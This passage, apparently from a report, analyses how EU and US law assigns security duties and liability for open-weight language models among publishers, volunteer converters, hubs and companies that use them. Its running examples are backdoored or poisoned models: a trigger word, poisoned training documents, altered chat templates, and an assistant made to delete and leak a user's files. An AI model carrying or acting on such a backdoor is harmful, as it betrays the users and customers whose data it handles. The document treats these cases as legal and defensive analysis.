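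CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, and some could become official reporters of vulnerabilities. If publishers became numbering authorities for their own models, they would bring knowledge of the training that outsiders lack. They would also be the first to decide whether a flaw in their own weights counts as a vulnerability.

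## What EU law requires of publishers, maintainers and adopters

Assigning a CVE number to a flaw does not oblige anyone to fix it, but two EU laws place binding duties on some of the organisations that handle a model. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that companies supply in the EU. The AI Act (2024) regulates AI models and the systems built on them. Both can apply to companies based outside the EU, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, if they supply the EU market.

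The Cyber Resilience Act mainly applies to manufacturers, with lighter duties for importers, distributors and "open-source software stewards". The AI Act applies to providers and deployers. Neither law uses the categories of publisher, maintainer, hub and adopter, and a company can have a role under one law and none under the other.

On 27 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, predicts that the authorities enforcing the Act will treat the guidance as their reference point.

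### Who the Cyber Resilience Act covers

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. The Act applies only if they supply the product in the course of a commercial activity. Charging for the product is the obvious sign of commercial activity, but giving software away can also count if the supplier uses it to make money from other services.

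Free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise falls outside the manufacturer rules. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and controls its releases, not with people who only contribute code. A donation link does not make a project commercial, but donations that are effectively required for access can.

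An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. Orrick reports that a company offering free and paid versions of the same open-source program has a steward's duties for the free one.

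A volunteer who converts a Qwen model to GGUF and earns nothing from it is therefore outside the Act. A company that publishes conversions to win customers for a paid service might be a steward or a manufacturer, depending on how it makes money.

Hosting a product on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it. A hub becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. It would then have to check the product's markings and stop supplying any product it had reason to think broke the rules. Hugging Face therefore probably has no duty under the Act to inspect the chat templates that users upload. But because it publishes the diffusers library, whose flaws let malicious repositories run code, it is probably at least a steward for that library.

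An adopter that uses a model only in its own work has no duties under the Act, because it supplies nothing to the market. The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) says the Act also generally excludes websites that people use only through a browser, unless they support a product's function. The garden centre could therefore put a chatbot on its website without becoming a manufacturer.

Cursor is in a different position because its users install an editor on their computers. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the remote software and the product needs it for one of its functions. Composer 2, which runs remotely, probably meets that test.

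### Whether weights are software

Under the Act, software must consist of "computer code". A chat template and any Python files in a model package fit this definition fairly easily, but weights are harder to classify. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), explains that computer code can generally mean machine code or source code. A processor executes machine code directly, while people write source code in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that an inference engine reads and multiplies, much as a photo viewer reads the numbers in an image file.

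The argument for including weights is that they do the job that a programmer's instructions do in ordinary software. Without them the engine cannot answer a question, and changing them changes what the product does. Leaving them out would also exclude the part of the package where a backdoor is hardest to find. This is a good reason for the law to cover weights, but the wording of the definition favours a narrower reading that excludes them. The draft's explanation of "computer code" does not mention weights, so the question is unsettled.

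Whether model weights count as software matters less for a finished product than for a bare download. A company that sells an app containing a model must secure the whole app, and the Act requires it to protect stored data and configuration as well as programs. A publisher that released only weights could argue that it had supplied no software, but most language model packages include a chat template, which weakens that argument.

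### Whether open weights are open source

If weights are software, a free release might still qualify for the lighter open-source rules. The Act requires both a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software and source code that is "openly shared". The Commission's draft guidance treats these as separate conditions, so the licence alone is not enough. According to Orrick, the final guidance also requires publicly available source code.

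It is unclear what counts as a trained model's source code. It could be everything needed to rebuild the model, including the training program and the data. Publishers rarely release all of that, so on that reading most open-weight models would not meet a requirement to release source code.

A model's source code could instead be its weights, since people work on those when they adapt a model. The draft partly supports this reading, because it says that users need source code to modify software, and Cursor modified Kimi K2.5 extensively with only the weights. However, a file of learned numbers doesn't match the draft's description of source code. A model released without training data or training code therefore has a weak claim to be open source under this Act, though neither the Act nor the draft's definition expressly rules it out.

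Failing the test would make a publisher a manufacturer only if the publisher were also acting commercially, so nothing would change for an unpaid volunteer. But it could matter a great deal to a company that gives away weights and sells hosted access to the same model. The company might have only a steward's duties for the free release if that release counts as open source, but could otherwise owe a manufacturer's full duties, including years of security support for copies it cannot recall.

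The Commission has been preparing separate guidance on how the two laws fit together. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions*, reported that its drafters had listed scope and definitions among the open questions. Minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) give a tentative adoption date of the end of 2026. The topics listed there are security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting, so the guidance may not settle the status of weights.

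### Due diligence on a free component

A manufacturer's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. It must assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates. It must also list at least the product's main components and give users a contact point for reporting flaws.

These duties extend to parts that the manufacturer did not make. Suppose a software company sells shops a customer-service app that runs a volunteer's GGUF conversion of a Qwen model. The company must exercise due diligence on that file, even though it was free and its maker is outside the Act. How much it must do depends on the risk, and the Act's introduction suggests four kinds of check:

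- Look for the CE marking, by which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU rules. An unpaid volunteer's file won't have one.
- See whether the component receives regular security updates. Many conversions never get any.
- Search public databases for known vulnerabilities. The existing entries mostly concern the software around models.
- Carry out additional security tests.

For a volunteer's conversion, most of the evidence will have to come from the last of these. The company could compare the file's chat template with Alibaba's and scan the weights, or it could quantise Alibaba's weights itself instead of using the volunteer's file.

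The law does not require proof that the model file is free of backdoors, which no current test could provide. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would not cover an undiscovered backdoor. But a company that tested nothing and gave the model access to customers' records would struggle to show that it had been diligent. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a manufacturer does not become responsible for a free component's own compliance but remains responsible for the whole product that contains it.

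If a company builds an app on a volunteer's open-weight model and finds a backdoor in the model, it must report the backdoor to the volunteer, correct its own app and share any fix it has developed. The volunteer has no legal duty to reply, so the company cannot defend a flawed app by saying that it reported the problem and is waiting for an answer.

#### Keeping a model secure for five years

The manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Models go out of date much faster. Moonshot, for example, has already followed Kimi K2.5 with K3. A manufacturer could therefore have to maintain a model that its publisher has stopped improving.

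Under the Act, a manufacturer that releases substantially modified versions of its software may fix only the latest version if existing users can move to it for free and without extra costs to adapt their hardware or other software. An update that replaced a small model with one needing more memory could fail this condition.

A substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The manufacturer must then reassess the product. Anyone else who makes such a change and supplies the result commercially becomes a manufacturer. Thomas Murray notes that the test is the change's effect on security risk, regardless of its size. Adding ten lines to a chat template could therefore be a substantial modification, while a conversion that rewrites every weight might not be.

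Security updates usually don't count as substantial modifications. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes changes that make routine fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work. Retraining a model to remove a backdoor is harder to call routine, because it can also change the model's other behavior. The company would need to test the new weights before it could say whether the update was a substantial modification.

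#### Leaving the checks to users

A manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. LM Studio told Fogel and colleagues that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. But if the Act covers LM Studio's program, the company would find it hard to leave malicious chat templates out of its assessment, because researchers reported that risk to it in June 2025.

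According to Orrick, the guidance tells manufacturers to judge risks by the Act's standard, not by their own risk tolerance or costs. If the available safeguards are not enough, manufacturers may have to change the design. Displaying the template might not be enough, because it would not protect users who cannot read it. The company might also have to compare the template with a known original.

### Reporting deadlines and fines

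Manufacturers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products sold before the reporting obligations began. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that these obligations took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the report also goes to a national response team.

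Suppose the app company establishes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an attacker has used the marmalade backdoor to steal a shop's customer records. The company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after it became aware, it must describe the flaw in general terms and say what users can do about it. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. If the company blocks the trigger word on Friday, the 14 days start then, even if replacing the model takes months.

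The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, and the final report is due within a month of the second notification. In both cases the manufacturer must also inform affected users, which it can do only if it has a way to reach them.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Thomas Murray reports that the guidance takes this to mean a reasonable degree of certainty after a prompt initial assessment. If a model misbehaves in only some of its answers, the date when the manufacturer reached that certainty is open to dispute. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the company will need its own dated record of the tests it ran.

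The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration, such as Katie Paxton-Fear's backdoored model, does not trigger it. Mir2k's altered templates could trigger it if a manufacturer had built one into a product and an attacker had used it against a customer.

From December 2027 the Act will also allow anyone to report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA. If the report concerns active exploitation, the national team must inform the manufacturer. This will give researchers another route when a company turns them away, though the company may still disagree with them.

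The largest fines are for breaking the essential security requirements or the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting, and can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Importers and distributors face up to €10 million or 2%, and anyone who gives the authorities misleading information in reply to a request faces up to €5 million or 1%. Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and they cannot fine stewards at all.

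Only the Act's reporting article and its rules on assessment bodies apply before December 2027. On a literal reading, the article on fines does not yet apply, so the reporting duty has started before the fines meant to enforce it. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are also exempt from requirements other than reporting, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

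### What the AI Act asks of publishers

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, so its duties don't depend on whether weights count as software. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, for payment or free. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, a timeline of both laws, lists 2 August 2025 as the start of providers' duties and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

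Article 53 of the AI Act sets out four main duties. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must use a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution, and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use.

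This test requires neither the training data nor the training code. A model could therefore be open source under the AI Act but fail the Cyber Resilience Act's test. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or restricts the licence to non-commercial use. An exempt provider must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

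The exemption removes the duty to give companies that build on the model information that could have helped them with their own security checks. Publishers must still provide a summary of the training data, but it describes the data in general terms and would not help anyone find 250 poisoned documents.

#### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious, large-scale harm. The AI Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and work to reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it.

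This cybersecurity duty mainly requires providers to keep intruders away from the model. Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to maintain this protection until they publish the weights for download. Adopters still benefit, because an intruder who reached the stored weights before release could plant a backdoor in every copy. But the duty doesn't require publishers to protect copies that volunteers later convert, or to prove that their training data was clean.

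Under the code, publishers are also expected to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. This would make it harder for a publisher to claim after a failure that no one had been responsible for security.

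Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model passes the threshold. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. For Kimi K2.5, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold. But the estimate leaves out the training of the earlier model that Moonshot started from and any later reinforcement learning. Moonshot is much better placed to know the total.

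### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

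Quantising a model or editing its chat template involves no training in the usual sense, so the volunteers who make GGUF files stay far below the threshold. The garden centre would too if it fine-tuned a Qwen model on its customers' questions. Cursor may have exceeded the threshold with Composer 2. A Cursor employee said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining. If that refers to computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then itself be the provider of a general-purpose model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU.

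On the same figures, the two companies' combined training would use at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which also raises the question of systemic risk. That calculation relies on a rough estimate and one employee's remark, so it shows only that Cursor should answer the question.

Computing power is a poor guide to how much security risk a modifier adds. Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor with ten training examples, and a backdoor in an altered chat template needs none. The compute threshold may sensibly spare small developers paperwork, but it also leaves out the maintainers who can compromise a model with the least computing power.

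### High-risk uses

The AI Act's most detailed security rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and protect it against attack. Article 15 mentions the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. A company that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model must therefore guard against poisoning itself, whatever the publisher has done.

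An organisation that uses a high-risk system is its deployer and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could help investigators find out when a backdoor first activated.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the Open Source Initiative's timeline, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate.

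The same weights can create different legal duties depending on how they are used. A Qwen model that answers questions about compost is not a high-risk system. If the garden centre's technician used it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the garden centre would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, even though it sells no software.

A company that sells such a tool may have to comply with both laws. To avoid two separate cybersecurity assessments, the Cyber Resilience Act treats a product that meets its requirements as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. The manufacturer's declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires.

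### Duties of each party

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Unsettled for weights. A manufacturer's duties if the release is a commercial product, possibly a steward's if it is open source | Copyright policy and training summary. Documentation too, unless the open-source exemption applies. Testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |
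| Volunteer maintainer | None if the work is not commercial | None for conversions or light fine-tuning. A provider's duties if retraining passes the one-third threshold |
| Hub | None for hosting alone. A distributor's duties if it supplies products commercially, and possibly a steward's or manufacturer's for its own software | Generally none for hosting another party's model |
| Company selling a product | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents now. Due diligence, secure design and updates from December 2027 | A provider's duties if the product is high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028. Model duties if it retrains past the threshold |
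| Company using the model internally | None | A deployer's duties if the use is high-risk, and a provider's too if it built the system |

The company that sells the product has the clearest duties, although it usually knows less about the model's training than the publisher does. The volunteers who make most of the quantised files have almost no duties. Sellers therefore have a reason to choose maintainers who sign and document their work, but this incentive doesn't apply when people download a file for their own use.

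A company that uses a model internally may have security duties under other EU laws. If a garden centre's AI assistant handles customers' names and addresses, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the business to protect that data, whoever published the model. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive also covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy and transport, and can require them to check the security of their suppliers.

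## Who pays for the damage

A regulator can fine a company for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate the victims. They have to find someone who owes them money under a contract or a liability law, or an insurer that has agreed to cover the loss.

### What the licences promise

An adopter who downloads an open-weight model accepts its licence, which usually leaves the risk with the adopter. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, standard open-source software licence, and Moonshot used a modified version for Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 use Apache 2.0, another standard licence. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 3.3.

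| Licence | Promise that the model works or is safe | What the publisher refuses to pay for | Claims by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1, and Kimi K2.5 with changes) | None | Any claim | No provision |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Qwen3) | None | Any damages, unless the law requires payment or the publisher has agreed in writing | Anyone who adds their own warranty must cover the contributors for claims that result from it |
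| Llama 3.3 Community License | None | Lost profits and indirect losses | The user must cover Meta for claims about the user's own use of the model |

The licence protects Meta against claims from third parties as well as from its own users. If a customer sued Meta over the garden centre's Llama-based assistant, Meta could ask the garden centre to bear the cost.

But a licence cannot take away the rights of people who never accepted it, so Meta's terms do not stop an adopter's customer from suing over a leaked address. The law also limits disclaimers between the publisher and the adopter. California's Civil Code, for example, voids contract terms that excuse people from their own fraud or wilful injury to others. A publisher that deliberately planted a backdoor probably could not rely on the words "as is", but the adopter would have to prove that the publisher planted it.

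A paying customer may get an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses or legal costs. Since 2023, IBM has offered one to customers who use its open-weight Granite models through its own platform, and its subsidiary Red Hat offers one with its AI software. Both cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the model copied someone's work, but not losses from stolen passwords. A large customer such as Cursor may be able to negotiate cover for a security breach, but a small business such as a garden centre normally has to accept the seller's standard terms.

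### What insurers exclude

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, one of which removes cover for injury and property damage arising from it. Even without that exclusion, a business could struggle to claim for wiped files, because standard US general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property.

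A separate cyber policy is more likely to cover a breach, although it may exclude some government attacks. In August 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. The leak of a garden centre's customer list would be far too minor for that exclusion to apply, even if a foreign government had planted the backdoor. But individual policies can have wider exclusions, so the garden centre should read its own before connecting a model to customer data.

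### What the EU's Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, even if they took every reasonable care. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier, so the new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026.

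Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) explains that lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under those rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, so the old rules should apply to that release. An app that first goes on sale in January 2027 would fall under the new rules even if it contained Kimi K2.5, and the app's manufacturer would be liable for defects in the whole product.

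#### Who may claim and for what

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

Suppose a self-employed designer buys a desktop assistant that runs a volunteer's conversion of a Qwen model. A phrase in a downloaded document triggers a backdoor, and the assistant deletes some files and sends others to an attacker.

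| The designer's loss | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Family photos with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Family photos with a free backup | Usually no, because restoring them costs nothing |
| Files for a client | No, because the designer uses the data for work |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used only for work | No |
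| Money that the assistant sent to the attacker | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Private messages that the attacker read | Not for the leak itself, but data protection law may allow a claim |

The Directive therefore largely excludes backdoors that steal information or money, which are probably the most attractive kind to criminals. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly reports that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will have to pay for harm to people without proof of fault, but not for lost money. It contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan's terms, which leave losses from an AI agent with the customer.

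Victims of a leak may have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation. In a 2023 case about a breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. If the garden centre's assistant leaked home addresses, the customers could bring such a claim against the garden centre, even though a stranger had planted the backdoor.

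#### Why a breached business cannot use it

A company whose systems are breached cannot recover its own losses under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim. A sole trader is a natural person but still could not recover the main costs of a breach. The Directive does not cover lost sales or investigation costs when no covered damage caused them, and it does not cover damage to customer records because they are professional data.

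The Directive leaves claims based on contract or negligence intact, so a business that suffers a breach has to rely on those. Negligence claims may not help much. Germany's general negligence provision, for instance, protects interests such as health and property but does not normally cover purely financial loss. A business that wants its supplier to pay for a breach therefore needs a contract that makes the supplier liable, but the licence for a free download usually excludes liability.

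#### Which companies have to pay

The manufacturer of the finished product is the most obvious defendant. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer, because customers will assume it made the product or stands behind it.

The maker of a defective component can also be liable, but it is unclear whether weights count as one. The Directive lists AI systems as software but says that information, such as the contents of media files or "mere source code", is not a product. A publisher could argue that weights are information too. That argument is weaker when a company has built the weights into an app, because the Directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible". Weights could fit this definition even if they do not count as computer code under the Cyber Resilience Act.

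The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An unpaid volunteer who publishes a GGUF conversion should therefore owe nothing under it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights, since the company may do so to attract customers to a paid service. heise's *Software providers beware* reports continuing debate about how far the exemption extends. Januschewsky, who writes for small Austrian businesses, doubts that it covers a free tool on a company's own website. The Directive also describes such software as having openly shared source code, so it is unclear whether open weights qualify, as it is under the Cyber Resilience Act.

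A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product takes on liability for it. If the designer's assistant deletes the family photos because of a backdoor in the volunteer's file, the company that sold the assistant has to compensate the designer and cannot recover the money from the volunteer under the Directive. If the component came from a commercial supplier instead, the designer could claim the full amount from either company. Whichever company paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law, unless the supplier was a small software firm and the two companies had agreed in advance that the supplier would not have to contribute.

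A company that supplies a substantially modified product counts as its manufacturer, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, but here it can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. That could help a company that changed only the chat template of a model with poisoned weights. A company that fine-tuned the whole model would find this harder to prove, because it would have changed most of the weights.

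Victims may struggle to sue a publisher outside the EU, so the Directive also makes the importer and the publisher's authorised representative liable. If a victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. This rule could affect a European reseller that charges for access to a Chinese model. It probably does not apply to a hub that only hosts free downloads, because the rule for online platforms applies only if consumers can make contracts with traders there and the platform appears to be the supplier or to control the supplier.

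#### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, any ability it has to learn after sale, and the cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. A vulnerability can itself be the defect. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a seller could not avoid liability merely by telling customers to review the model. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will still have to decide which software errors entitle victims to compensation.

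Under the Directive, the manufacturer has to pay in full even if an attacker who exploited a weakness also caused the damage. A court may reduce the payment if the victim was at fault, for example by ignoring a security update. Article 15 prevents the manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so the disclaimers in the open-weight licences would have no effect on the designer's claim.

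A manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, unless it came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of a necessary security update. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. This second defence could be important for backdoors. A manufacturer might argue that no existing scanner could have found the backdoor in its model, and the claimant might reply that Microsoft's scanner would have found it, or that the publisher could have found the poisoned examples in the training data.

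Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany will still let makers of most products avoid liability by showing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The maker of an assistant with an undiscoverable backdoor might therefore owe compensation to a user in Finland but not to one in Germany.

#### How many countries are ready

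Each EU country has to put the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but, according to Januschewsky, its government had still not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December.

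If a country misses the deadline, victims there cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough if existing law does not treat software as a product.

### Liability in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from state courts, so it varies by state. No reported US decision appears to address whether a publisher must pay for damage caused by a security flaw in model weights, or whether volunteers who write open-source software must pay for damage caused by a vulnerability in their code, so lawyers have to argue from older rules.

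#### Negligence

A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage that the law recognises. This is easier to show against a garden centre that collects customers' data than against a model publisher that doesn't know who those customers are. If the garden centre connected a model to its customer database without checking the model file or limiting the model's access, a claimant's lawyer could cite published guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA as evidence of what a careful business does. The guidance is not law, though, and a court might not expect as much from a small shop as from a bank.

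An attacker's crime can defeat a negligence claim if it was so unexpected that the defendant should not be held liable for it. This defence is weaker when the precautions at issue were meant to prevent crime. An adopter that leaves a database open to an unknown model can foresee theft. An honest publisher that trained on poisoned web text has a stronger defence, because it may have had no warning that anyone had targeted its data.

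#### Product liability

Product liability usually covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, a design defect is a flaw in the design, and a warning defect is a failure to warn users of a foreseeable danger. A conversion that someone secretly altered looks most like a manufacturing defect, for which a commercial seller can be liable even if it was careful. Weak resistance to hijacking is closer to a design defect, for which the claimant normally has to show that a safer design was feasible.

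Model weights may not count as a product under liability law. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that software might be different. The case concerned readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* who became critically ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with its help. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, but only where they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Because that case was about a hosted app, a publisher of bare weights could still argue that its files are more like the book.

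Product liability generally applies to those in the business of supplying products. A volunteer who converts models as a hobby probably falls outside it, as under the EU's rules. A hub would have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over material their users upload.

#### Purely financial losses

Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money usually cannot sue for negligence or product liability and has to rely on a contract. Most losses from a breach are purely financial, so the rule blocks many claims that would otherwise look strong.

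States apply it differently. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue after criminals stole their data and used it to file false tax returns, even though their losses were financial. The court held that UPMC took on a duty to protect the data when it required employees to hand it over, and that the criminals' involvement did not end that duty. A court that followed this reasoning could hold the garden centre responsible for its customers' data, but the case against Alibaba would be harder because it never collected the data.

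Businesses have also found exceptions to the rule. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million. The ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, and Delta was a paying customer whose computers CrowdStrike could update remotely. The decision is therefore of limited use to an adopter suing a publisher over a free file it chose to download.

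#### Proposed and existing statutes

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would make developers easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. A company that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer.
- The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by people outside any contract with them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
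- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
- A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

None of these is law, and Congress would have to start over on any bill it has not passed by early January 2027. The term "unintended action" is also hard to apply to a backdoor. If an outsider poisoned the publisher's training data, the publisher did not intend the resulting action, so it might have to pay for the victim's loss. But if a maintainer planted the backdoor later, making the original publisher pay would hold it liable for work it could not see or stop. A workable law would have to define who counts as the developer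 after each modification.

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This can apply to publishers, maintainers and adopters. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else caused the harm, so the law does not decide who is liable. California also lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each when a larger business's poor security exposes certain data, such as account logins. Residents do not have to prove a financial loss, which avoids much of the difficulty with the economic loss rule.

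### Proving a case when the attacker is unknown

Under the Product Liability Directive, the designer's claim against the company that sold the assistant can succeed even if the designer never learns who planted the backdoor. The designer has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not who created the defect.

Proving a claim could be hard because the assistant may misbehave only occasionally, and an update may have replaced the model before anyone investigates. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and the exact files it shipped. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. They can also order the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

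The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, this could include a security requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The designer then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how an AI system works. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may set an even lower threshold. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that a separate virus deleted the photos.

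These disclosure rules cover only evidence that the defendant has, so if the designer sues the seller of the assistant, the Directive does not require Alibaba to hand over Qwen's training data. The seller may want that data even more than the designer does, because it has to find the source of the backdoor before it can recover its costs from anyone else. If Alibaba's signed weights do not contain the backdoor, the fault probably lies in the volunteer's conversion, and the seller has to pay for the damage itself.

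An American negligence claim is harder. A claimant normally has to show that a particular defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If the backdoor is equally likely to have come from the publisher, the maintainer or the company that sold the product, each has a one-in-three chance of being the source, so a claim that depends on identifying the source fails against all of them.

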